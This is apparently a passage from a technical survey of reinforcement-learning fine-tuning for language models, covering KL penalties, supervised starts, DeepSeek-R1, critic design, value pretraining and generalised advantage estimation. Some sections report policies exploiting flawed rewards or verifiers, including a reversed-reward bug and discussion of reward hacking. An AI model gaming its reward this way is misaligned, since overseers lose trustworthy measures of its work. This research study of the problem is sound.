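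The formula also preserves the reference model's proportions among responses with equal rewards. If the reference model produces one correct method twice as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and the rarer method remains in use. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct responses is equally good, and training may settle on a single one. But if a verifier accepts some wrong responses, the formula also preserves their share relative to the correct ones.

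Ziegler and colleagues checked how close PPO comes to the optimum on a task where they knew the reward exactly. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from a 124-million-parameter reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, PPO's reward was well below the optimum for the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

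### Early evidence for a supervised start

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran PPO, and their own variant of it that blocks unlikely tokens, from both a pretrained model and a supervised fine-tuned one on seven text-generation tasks. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters for one task and T5 with 220 million for the rest. Three tasks needed the supervised start: writing a sentence that contains a given set of words, describing a table, and answering questions about a story. On the first two, the pretrained model scored very low before training, and reinforcement learning from it then taught the policy to repeat parts of its input.

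Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks by automatic measures. Human raters judged five of the tasks and rated the combination higher on only three. Casual dialogue was the one task where the combination did not win by either automatic measures or human ratings. The supervised model performed poorly on that task, and reinforcement learning did better when it did not start from that model.

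The supervised start added little where the pretrained model already had some skill. One task was to continue film reviews as positively as possible, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The pretrained model scored 0.489, the supervised model 0.539, PPO from the pretrained model 0.602, and PPO from the supervised model 0.626. Removing the KL penalty had a much larger effect, raising PPO's sentiment score to 0.838. But it also raised perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, from 33.8 to 41.9.

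In these comparisons the starting model was also the reference model, so the experiments changed both at once. Ramamurthy and colleagues attributed much of the benefit to the reference model. A reference model that can't do the task pulls the policy back towards nonsense, as the formula for the optimum suggests.

In summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, policies trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, when they started from a supervised model rather than plain GPT-2. But labelers preferred the policy without a supervised start 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% of the time on news.

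The preferred policy, which had no supervised start, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of its output on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the policy with a supervised start. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy on each dataset, 26 and 29 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 from the supervised-start policy. They also suspected that labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The supervised start had trained the policy to paraphrase, and it still did so after reinforcement learning, although this reward penalised paraphrasing.

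In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried skipping SFT on a larger model. They normally initialized both the policy and the reference model from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that they had fine-tuned on a million instructions. When they started PPO from the model before this fine-tuning, its language ability deteriorated severely and its reward stayed below that of the SFT model. They called a supervised start indispensable. Their results support this claim for a chat assistant of this size trained with a learned reward model, but they come from short runs on a subset of the data.

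The same team found the KL penalty critical to stable training. In ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising but human and GPT-4 judgments did not improve with it, and the policy wrote longer and more predictable responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, training remained stable for much longer, and quality improved while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The two results may be compatible, since a penalty that small may hardly matter compared with the reward.

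### Mixing pretraining into PPO

Staying near the SFT model does not guarantee that the policy keeps its other abilities. InstructGPT lost ground on public benchmarks despite its KL penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective for text from the original pretraining data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

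Here $R(x,y)$ is again the reward minus the KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference model, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and $\kappa=27.8$. The second term is ordinary next-token training. For each small batch, the algorithm computed the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient in turn and added them. The run used 256,000 responses and eight times as many pretraining examples. It took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

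A stronger KL penalty was an alternative to the pretraining term. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ over a range of values, the reward fell substantially, and performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD, never fully recovered. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. In a similar test, the pretraining term restored performance on both benchmarks with little loss of reward, although the final model still trailed GPT-3 on them and on translation. Adding the term hardly changed labelers' preferences.

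A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on the policy's responses to the training prompts, which contained few tasks like the benchmarks. Pretraining text covers much more, so training on it can protect abilities that those prompts never exercise. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, where PPO lowered the score and adding pretraining data recovered part of the drop.

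### Starting from a base model

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a large model could skip SFT. The company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it skipped SFT because human-written reasoning often omits reflection and checking, which might limit the policy's exploration. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

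The base model's exploration was far from random, since at a pass rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. The pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model like this already produces correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to reward them, which is what the supervised start was meant to ensure.

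R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewrote them in a more natural style with the help of people and another model, and used them for SFT before further training. The scores at each stage show what this bought:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (preference) |
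|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on the rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

SFT made the model much better at following instructions, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost accuracy on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that SFT may hinder exploration, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The paper attributes Dev1's lower score to the small size of the SFT dataset, and the later run also had an extra reward for keeping to one language.

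Smaller models gained more from imitation than from reinforcement learning alone. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after it was trained to imitate R1's responses. DAPO later raised the score for reinforcement learning alone to 50.0%, and VAPO, an actor-critic method, raised it to 60.4%.

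Imitation and reinforcement learning also work well in sequence. Among the 7-billion-parameter models in the survey, reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 36.7% in one project and 43.3% in another. A model trained only to imitate R1 reached 55.5%, and one project raised that model's score to 69.8% by adding reinforcement learning. The comparison favours imitation because R1's responses contain knowledge from a far larger model, but this is a practical advantage for developers who have access to such a model.

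### How much supervised training to do first

Some behaviours are too unusual for a base model to discover. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains a model to build a small database and look up facts in it while reasoning. Reinforcement learning from the base model failed even with a tailored prompt and rewards for the correct format. The policy rarely produced valid database entries and instead answered from memory. A short period of SFT was enough to make the method work. Policies that started from earlier SFT checkpoints scored lower at first but ended at about the same level.

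The content of the demonstrations matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests 3-billion-parameter Llama models with few training problems, noisy rewards, or rewards derived from the model's own answers. The models learned substantially only after SFT on written-out reasoning. SFT on final answers alone did not help, even after extra pretraining.

More SFT can also leave less for reinforcement learning to improve. *PriFT* (2026) compares ordinary SFT with DFT, a variant that reweights tokens during training, by running DAPO on the models each produces, at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. DFT produced the better model before reinforcement learning, but that model gained less from it. The difference was clearest in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The paper attributes this to DFT concentrating probability on a narrower set of solutions,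 which leaves the policy fewer alternatives to find and reinforce. The paper's own method, which uses the pretrained model to guide SFT, produced a strong starting model that reinforcement learning could still improve.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar view. Long supervised training may suit a model that will receive no further training, but early checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning. The SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score may therefore be the wrong one to start from. More direct tests are to run reinforcement learning briefly from several checkpoints, or to measure the share of problems each checkpoint solves at least once in many attempts.

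### Dropping the KL penalty

Much work on reasoning since 2025 has removed the penalty and therefore the reference model. *DAPO* argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, whereas training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while leaving it otherwise much the same. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains a model to reason over long documents, drops the penalty to encourage exploration. The penalty is also less necessary with a verifier, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit than a reward model does. Removing the reference model saves the memory it occupies and one pass over every response.

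PPO's version of the penalty may also discourage the policy from writing long responses, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, because it accumulates over the tokens. If the average drift is 0.01 nats per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats, and at $\beta=0.02$ the penalty is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss instead of putting the penalty in the reward.

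A more basic objection is that the penalty keeps the policy within a small region but leaves it maximising the same flawed reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and favours improving the reward itself. It also cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scaled up PPO on verifiable problems without a KL penalty.

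*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how well the penalty can protect against a verifier's mistakes. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not the direction, because it does not depend on which responses are correct. The probability of exploiting the verifier stays small only if it was small in the reference model and the KL divergence is also small. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any kind of response can change by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. At 0.02 nats, this limit is 10 percentage points. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment, it exceeds 100 percentage points, so the inequality provides no guarantee.

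Ziegler and colleagues had accidentally produced an extreme case when a bug reversed the reward but kept the policy's output close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

Defenders of the penalty value it mainly for stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs on reasoning, found that the policy's output became steadily less varied. Other remedies slowed this down, but the KL penalty was stronger and more stable. The paper concedes that as the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty can come to dominate the loss and stall progress. To address this, it recommends occasionally replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser. DeepSeek did something similar for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of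 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps.

If training converges before each reset, the formula for the optimum implies that every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ir/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. In the example with two answers, a second round would raise the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.98. Keeping the original reference model and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ gives the same target.

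The two procedures nevertheless gave different results in experiments with human-preference rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering the coefficient in this way was clearly better than keeping it fixed, but that resets were better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was found to be reliable in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the original model does not do. Frequent resets lose some of this benefit. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise over 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets gave more true reward for the same KL divergence.

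## Building and initialising the critic

To predict the reward of an unfinished response, the critic has to make sense of the text, so developers build it from a language model too. In such a model, a stack of layers (the body) turns the text up to each position into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. A final layer, the head, turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The critic keeps the body and replaces the head with one that outputs a single number:

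$$V_\phi(s_t)=w^\top h_t$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the new head has 2,048 weights, while a head for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 100 million.

Each hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so one pass over a finished response gives a valid prediction at every token. A reward model has the same architecture, but its training uses only the output at the last token.

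### One network or two

The policy and the critic can share one body with two heads, which avoids holding a second large model in memory. Stiennon and colleagues compared this design with two separate networks and found that the separate networks clearly earned more reward. They also favoured separate networks because the critic could then start as a copy of the reward model.

Sharing a body causes trouble because both training objectives change the same weights, so every correction to the value predictions also shifts the policy's token probabilities. These corrections can be large. In *S3AC*, an actor-critic method for long reasoning, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw much larger gradients in critic training than in policy training. A shared body would also have to use one learning rate for both, and developers usually want the critic to learn faster than the policy. Shen's team set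 the critic's learning rate at five times the policy's, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) set it at fifteen times in *T1*, a project to train an agent for command-line tasks.

The second network takes considerable memory and computing time. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 79 GB of memory per GPU for PPO with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and 64 GB for GRPO, which has no critic. In T1, the policy and the critic have 122 billion parameters each and take turns on the same GPUs. S3AC takes 27% to 40% more time per policy update than the version of GRPO that Shen and colleagues compared it with.

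### Critics smaller than the policy

A critic writes no responses, so it may not need to be as large as the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics with Qwen3 models. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve, but less than an equally large critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters was too small, but one with 4 billion was enough.

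Liu's team then tried averaging the predictions of two small critics. In other areas of reinforcement learning, critics start from random weights and make different errors, which partly cancel in the average. Here both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same responses, so their predictions were nearly identical and averaging helped little. The team therefore divided the responses to each prompt between the two critics. Both still saw every prompt, but they disagreed more, and averaging helped more. This way, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train the 14-billion-parameter policy, and two 4-billion-parameter critics beat GRPO by about 3 points. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic, and each training step was about 20 seconds shorter.

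The experiment with the larger policy doesn't isolate the effect of the second critic, because the runs with two critics also changed how the policy was trained. They skipped policy updates on the 20% of tokens where the critics agreed most, and excluded the tokens where the critics disagreed most from the entropy bonus. The runs with one critic used ordinary PPO. Dividing the responses also requires several responses per prompt (32 worked well), which removes one of the main advantages of using a critic, that it can learn from a single response.

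Larger critics generally predict better. Liu and colleagues used two critics with an 8-billion-parameter policy and found that the best score rose steadily with the size of the critics. They recommend the largest critics that fit in memory. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained value models on preference data and measured how often each gave the better of two responses a higher average value. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did so 64% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 68%, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 71%. Shen and colleagues found that a 397-billion-parameter critic had a lower and steadier prediction error than a 35-billion-parameter one, although the larger critic had also trained on more responses (1.85 million instead of 1.13 million).

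### Starting from the SFT model

The critic's body can start as a copy of the SFT model, which already handles the kind of text that the policy writes. Its head is new, and the size of the head's random starting weights matters at first. In S3AC a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the critic minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the final reward. A critic that always predicted zero would have a loss of 0.5. When Shen and colleagues drew the head's weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the loss averaged 0.72 over the first 20 updates, so the critic was worse than one that always predicted zero. With a standard deviation of about 0.0005, the average was 0.45. By the end of pretraining the two losses were close, at 0.24 and 0.21.

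A new head also dominates the early gradients. If $e_t=V_\phi(s_t)-R$ is the prediction error, the gradient for the head is $e_t h_t$, while the gradient passed back to the body is $e_t w$. The weights in $w$ start close to zero, so the body receives very little gradient. In a 35-billion-parameter critic, the 2,048 weights of the head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates.

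Training code often scales down the whole gradient when its size exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the small one in the body. With the usual limit of 1, this scaling happened in 99.7% of the critic's updates. Shen's team raised the limit to 10, which reduced the share to 12.5%. But the final loss was 0.20 with either limit or none, so the change had no measurable benefit for the critic's predictions.

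In at least one case, supervised fine-tuning matters less for the critic than for the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. The critic normally goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning before it guides a policy. Without supervised fine-tuning, its final mean squared error was 0.056 instead of 0.051. The main difference was that its reasoning varied much more in length.

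### Starting from the reward model

A reward model seems a natural starting point for a critic, because it has the right architecture and has already learned to tell good responses from bad ones. Early evidence from training on human preferences was mildly favourable. In the InternLM2 technical report (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024), a critic that began as a reward model had a higher loss than the alternative for roughly the first 20 iterations, then a lower one, and its policy earned more reward. Zheng and colleagues, in *Secrets of RLHF*, found that both starting points led to similar results, and recommended training the critic alone before PPO begins.

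The initial loss is higher because a reward model's training controls only its output at the end of a response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces OpenAI's work on summarisation, reports that earlier outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model in the project. In one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65 at the last three. As value predictions, these numbers would mean that a summary with a final score of 0.65 was expected to score very badly for most of its length.

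In long reasoning, the mismatch can ruin training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. They found that PPO with the standard settings, including a critic initialised from a reward model, quickly made the policy's responses much shorter and less accurate. Because the reward did not favour short answers, they looked for the cause in the advantages, which they found were more positive for earlier tokens.

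The bias comes partly from bootstrapping. PPO's advantage estimate depends on a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. At lower values, it depends more on how the critic's predictions change over the following tokens. An exact critic's predictions don't rise or fall on average, because each is already the average final reward over the possible continuations. A reward model's outputs, however, tend to rise as the response nears completion. Each token is credited with the rises still to come, so early tokens tend to get more credit.

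Yuan's team concluded that the policy wrote less because it learned to favour early tokens. This explanation is incomplete, since an error that depended only on a token's position would act as a baseline and cancel out on average. The error must also depend on which token the policy chooses. A token that moves the response towards its conclusion may raise the reward model's output more than one that starts another check, which would teach the policy to finish early.

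This may also explain why the same starting point worked for chat and summarisation. Those responses are much shorter, so the error has less room to build up. A KL penalty, which Yuan's team did not use, also usually keeps the policy close to its initial behaviour while the critic improves.

### Value pretraining

Yuan and colleagues remove the initial error by training the critic before the policy changes at all. Their procedure, value pretraining, has five steps:

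1. Freeze the policy, usually the SFT model.
2. Sample responses from it and score them with the verifier.
3. Train the critic to predict the final reward from every prefix of every response, using the squared error above.
4. Repeat with new responses until the value loss is low and the critic explains a large share of the variation in rewards.
5. Save the critic and load it at the start of each later training run.

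The target in step 3 is the Monte Carlo return, the observed reward. Because neither the policy nor the target depends on the critic, fitting the critic is ordinary supervised regression. The average outcome minimises squared error, so the critic learns the expected reward even though each response gives it only one outcome. If the policy succeeds from similar prefixes 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the best prediction is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

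In these experiments the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan's team thinks the critic was finding the right range of values in the fast phase and learning which steps are promising in the slow phase. Shen and colleagues give an example of what a critic can learn this way. On a multiple-choice question, the pretrained critic's prediction rose sharply from below zero towards zero when the response calculated 0.1622 and matched it to the option 0.1614.

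Too little or too much value pretraining hurts performance. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan's team suspects overfitting in the longest pretraining run.

The complete method, VC-PPO, also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, it scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. A version with value pretraining but without separate values of $\lambda$ scored 29.4%, which suggests that pretraining accounts for much of the gain. However, some of the increase from 5.6% to 29.4% may come from a different $\lambda$, because 29.4% is also the score listed for $\lambda=1$ in both networks, while ordinary PPO used 0.95. The results include no run that leaves out only the pretraining. The policy's behaviour gives more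 direct support for pretraining, since responses no longer collapsed in length with a pretrained critic.

### Explained variance

The value loss depends on the scale of the rewards, so developers also track explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{Var}\big[R_t-V_\phi(s_t)\big]}{\text{Var}\big[R_t\big]}$$

Here $R_t$ is the return at each token, and each variance is taken over all the tokens in a batch. An explained variance of 1 means the predictions follow the returns exactly, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. Suppose half the tokens belong to responses with a reward of 1 and half to responses with a reward of 0, so the variance of the returns is 0.25. If the variance of the prediction errors is 0.1, the explained variance is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions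 makes the policy's learning signal noisier than it would be without a critic.

The measure ignores constant errors, so a critic that is always too high by 5 can still score 1. The value loss would reveal this error, which is a good reason to watch both. Even an exact critic scores below 1 unless the text so far already determines the outcome. If every problem has a pass rate of 0.5 and nothing is decided until the last token, the exact predictions before that token are all 0.5 and score 0.

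The choice of prompts also affects the score. Near the end of training, the 35-billion-parameter critic in S3AC had an explained variance of 0.67 with one response per prompt and 0.37 with groups of eight. The group version discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. These are the prompts whose rewards are easiest to predict, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean a worse critic.

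Explained variance is most misleading when the target contains the critic's own predictions. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on bootstrapped targets with $\lambda=0.99$. Its explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was predicting its own earlier output, while policy training remained unstable. Explained variance measured against the observed reward was a more realistic indicator of the critic's quality.

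### How much warm-up helps

In T1, Yang's team trained the policy and an untrained critic together from the start. Explained variance began at −33.6, so the variance of the advantages was 34.6 times that of the raw returns, and their standard deviation was almost six times as large. Explained variance was negative in 30 of the 58 logged steps.

For the main run, the team first trained a critic together with a policy for one pass over about 14,600 command-line tasks and kept only the critic. They recalibrated it for two batches, then used it to guide a new policy. The critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Unlike in value pretraining, the policy was also learning during this warm-up.

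The two runs are not a controlled comparison, because they used different tasks and rewards. The run with the untrained critic rewarded only complete success, while the other gave credit for every test passed. One kind of reward may be easier for a critic to predict. Still, a difference this large at the first step is hard to explain by the tasks and reward alone.

A more accurate critic did not by itself produce a better policy. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times. This lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They attributed this to the reward, which was zero on most hard tasks even when the agent had made progress, so a better critic could not reveal that progress.

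In a small test, Qi and colleagues found no benefit from warming up the critic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, updating the critic and the policy together from the first iteration. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 responses, so the critic saw about 1,050 responses to each problem. It could learn each problem's difficulty quickly, and a few poor iterations at the start made little difference overall. In their larger experiments, including one with about 40,000 problems, they warmed up the critic for 15 iterations.

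Warm-up therefore seems most useful when prompts rarely repeat, responses are long, or the policy can lose valuable abilities in the first few updates. It takes little compute compared with a full run, as fifteen iterations would have been 1% of the small test.

### Which responses to pretrain on

Value pretraining, as Yuan's team describes it, trains the critic on responses from one fixed policy. The critic learns the right values for that policy but gets limited preparation for later ones. Shen and colleagues found that 5.0% of their initial policy's responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A critic trained only on the initial policy gets almost no examples of long, correct responses and learns that length is a sign of failure.

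They therefore pretrained a second critic on responses from policies of different strengths, taken from earlier experiments. It predicted returns better than the first critic at the start of policy training, but the first critic gradually caught up as it learned from new responses. After 1,600 updates, the policy trained with the second critic averaged 80.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9% for the policy trained with the first.

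The advantage is small and may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. The second critic trained on about 328,000 responses (7.1 billion tokens), and the first on about 66,000 (0.7 billion). The method also needs stronger policies to sample from, so it suits a laboratory that has already trained similar models. Mixing policies also has a theoretical drawback, because the critic learns an average value over several policies instead of the value for the one about to train. Shen's team corrects for this by continuing to update the critic during policy training.

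### Pretraining the critic and freezing it

Huang, Wang and colleagues go further and argue that training a critic alongside the policy is redundant when the reward comes from a fixed set of human preferences. No new judgments arrive after labelling ends, so a reward model trained on those labels and a critic trained on the reward model's scores add no information to the original data. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), trains a value model directly on the preference data, freezes it, and uses it to guide policy training without a reward model.

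The value model starts from the SFT model. Its prediction $Q_t=Q_\phi(\tau,s_t,a_t)$ is the expected final reward after writing token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of questions and answers from the policy in question, which should show the model what kind of policy it is evaluating. Training minimises

$$\big(r_t+Q_{t+1}-Q_t\big)^2$$

where $r_t$ is zero before the last token. At the last token it is the response's score, or simply 1 for a preferred response and −1 for a rejected one. The prediction at each token thus learns from the prediction at the next, and the reward spreads backwards from the end. During policy training, PPO uses the frozen model's output for each token as that token's advantage.

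DVPO matched or beat PPO on chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses to difficult prompts, DVPO scored 39.2 and PPO scored 36.3 when both started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. When both started from a model that the team had fine-tuned from the Llama 3 8B base model, DVPO scored 11.8 and PPO scored 11.7. In that second setting, DVPO used 60 GB of memory per GPU and took 48 seconds per step, compared with 79 GB and 70 seconds for PPO.

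The DVPO paper also proves that DVPO and the usual procedure give nearly the same policy gradient. The proof assumes that the frozen model's predictions stay close to the true values for the current policy. That assumption is the point in dispute, since the true values change as the policy does.

For example, suppose the policy completes a certain partial solution correctly 20% of the time before training and 80% of the time after. A frozen critic still predicts 0.2. If a token leads to this state from one worth 0.5, its advantage should be 0.3, but the frozen critic makes it −0.3, and the policy learns to avoid a good step. The input $\tau$ could in principle reduce such errors if it is kept up to date and the value model has learned from policies like the new one.

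The argument about information also overlooks that a critic trained alongside the policy, though it gets no new human judgments, learns from new responses how the current policy tends to complete a partial response. The preference data can't contain this, since people labelled it before the later versions of the policy existed. When a verifier provides the rewards, even the argument's premise is false, because every new response brings a new correct reward.

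Huang's team compared the two kinds of critic directly, using Llama 3 8B. On held-out response pairs from the training dataset, the frozen model picked the better response 68.1% of the time, and the critic from a finished PPO run did so 60.6% of the time. On pairs from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. Both tests favour the frozen model, which learned from responses written by many different models. Neither test measures how well PPO's critic performs its task of predicting rewards for its own policy's responses.

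The claim of redundancy is therefore plausible for short training on human preferences, where a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point and values change little. It is much less plausible for long reasoning, where the value of a response can change greatly during a single run, as the rise from 5.0% to 61.8% in S3AC shows. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed critic may fail when the policy changes a lot and can't make full use of new rewards. They suggest refreshing it periodically with new preference data.

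Another option is to freeze the critic later. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) starts its critic from the SFT model with a new head, trains it alone for 30 steps, and then trains it together with the policy. Over 800 steps, the critic learns from 563,200 responses scored by a verifier. The method then freezes the critic and uses it to train the policy further without the verifier. Because the critic and the policy come from the same run, the critic's predictions at least start this last stage matched to the policy.

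## From value predictions to token-level advantages

A critic outputs one prediction for each prefix of a response, while the policy gradient needs an advantage for each token. The simplest estimate compares the predictions before and after the token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This is the one-step residual, also called the temporal-difference error. $V$ is the critic's estimate of the true value, and $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$. Without KL penalties, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it is the final reward $R$. No reward remains after that, so $V(s_{T+1})=0$ and the last residual is $R-V(s_T)$.

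If the value predictions were exact, each residual would equal the token's true advantage. In practice, an error in $V(s_t)$ has no effect on the gradient on average, as with any baseline, but an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ depends on the token chosen and biases the gradient.

### Generalised advantage estimation

An estimate relies less on the critic if it covers more of the response before using a prediction. Adding up $k$ residuals in a row cancels the predictions in between:

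$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\delta_t+\delta_{t+1}+\dots+\delta_{t+k-1}=V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

If the sum runs to the end of the response, the last residual brings in the reward and the result is $R-V(s_t)$.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, took a weighted average of all these estimates, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 setting the weights. The one-step estimate gets a weight of $1-\lambda$, the two-step estimate $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, the three-step estimate $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$, and so on. The estimate that runs to the end takes whatever weight is left. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate longer than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

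$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). At $\lambda=0$ only the token's own residual counts. At $\lambda=1$ all the later residuals count in full, every prediction except the first cancels, and

$$\hat A_t=R-V(s_t)$$

Training code computes the advantages backwards from the last token, using the rule $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$, as NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* explains. This takes almost no computing time once the critic has made its predictions.

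### A four-token example

Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. At $\lambda=0.5$, the last token's advantage is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The third token's is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, the second's is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = −0.025, and the first's is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.025) = 0.0875.

| Token | Prediction before it | Residual ($\lambda=0$) | Advantage at $\lambda=0.5$ | Advantage at $\lambda=1$ |
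|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0875 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.025 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The sign of the second token's advantage depends on $\lambda$. The value prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after this token, but the response still succeeded. The policy becomes more likely to write the token again at $\lambda=1$ and slightly less likely at $\lambda=0.5$.

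If the critic is right, the policy succeeds from this point only 30% of the time, and the token's true advantage is −0.3. With $\lambda=1$, responses that contain the token get an advantage of 0.4 when they succeed and −0.6 when they fail, which averages to 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3. The $\lambda=1$ estimate is therefore correct on average, but it rewards the bad token in this successful response, whereas bootstrapping correctly penalizes the token from a single response.

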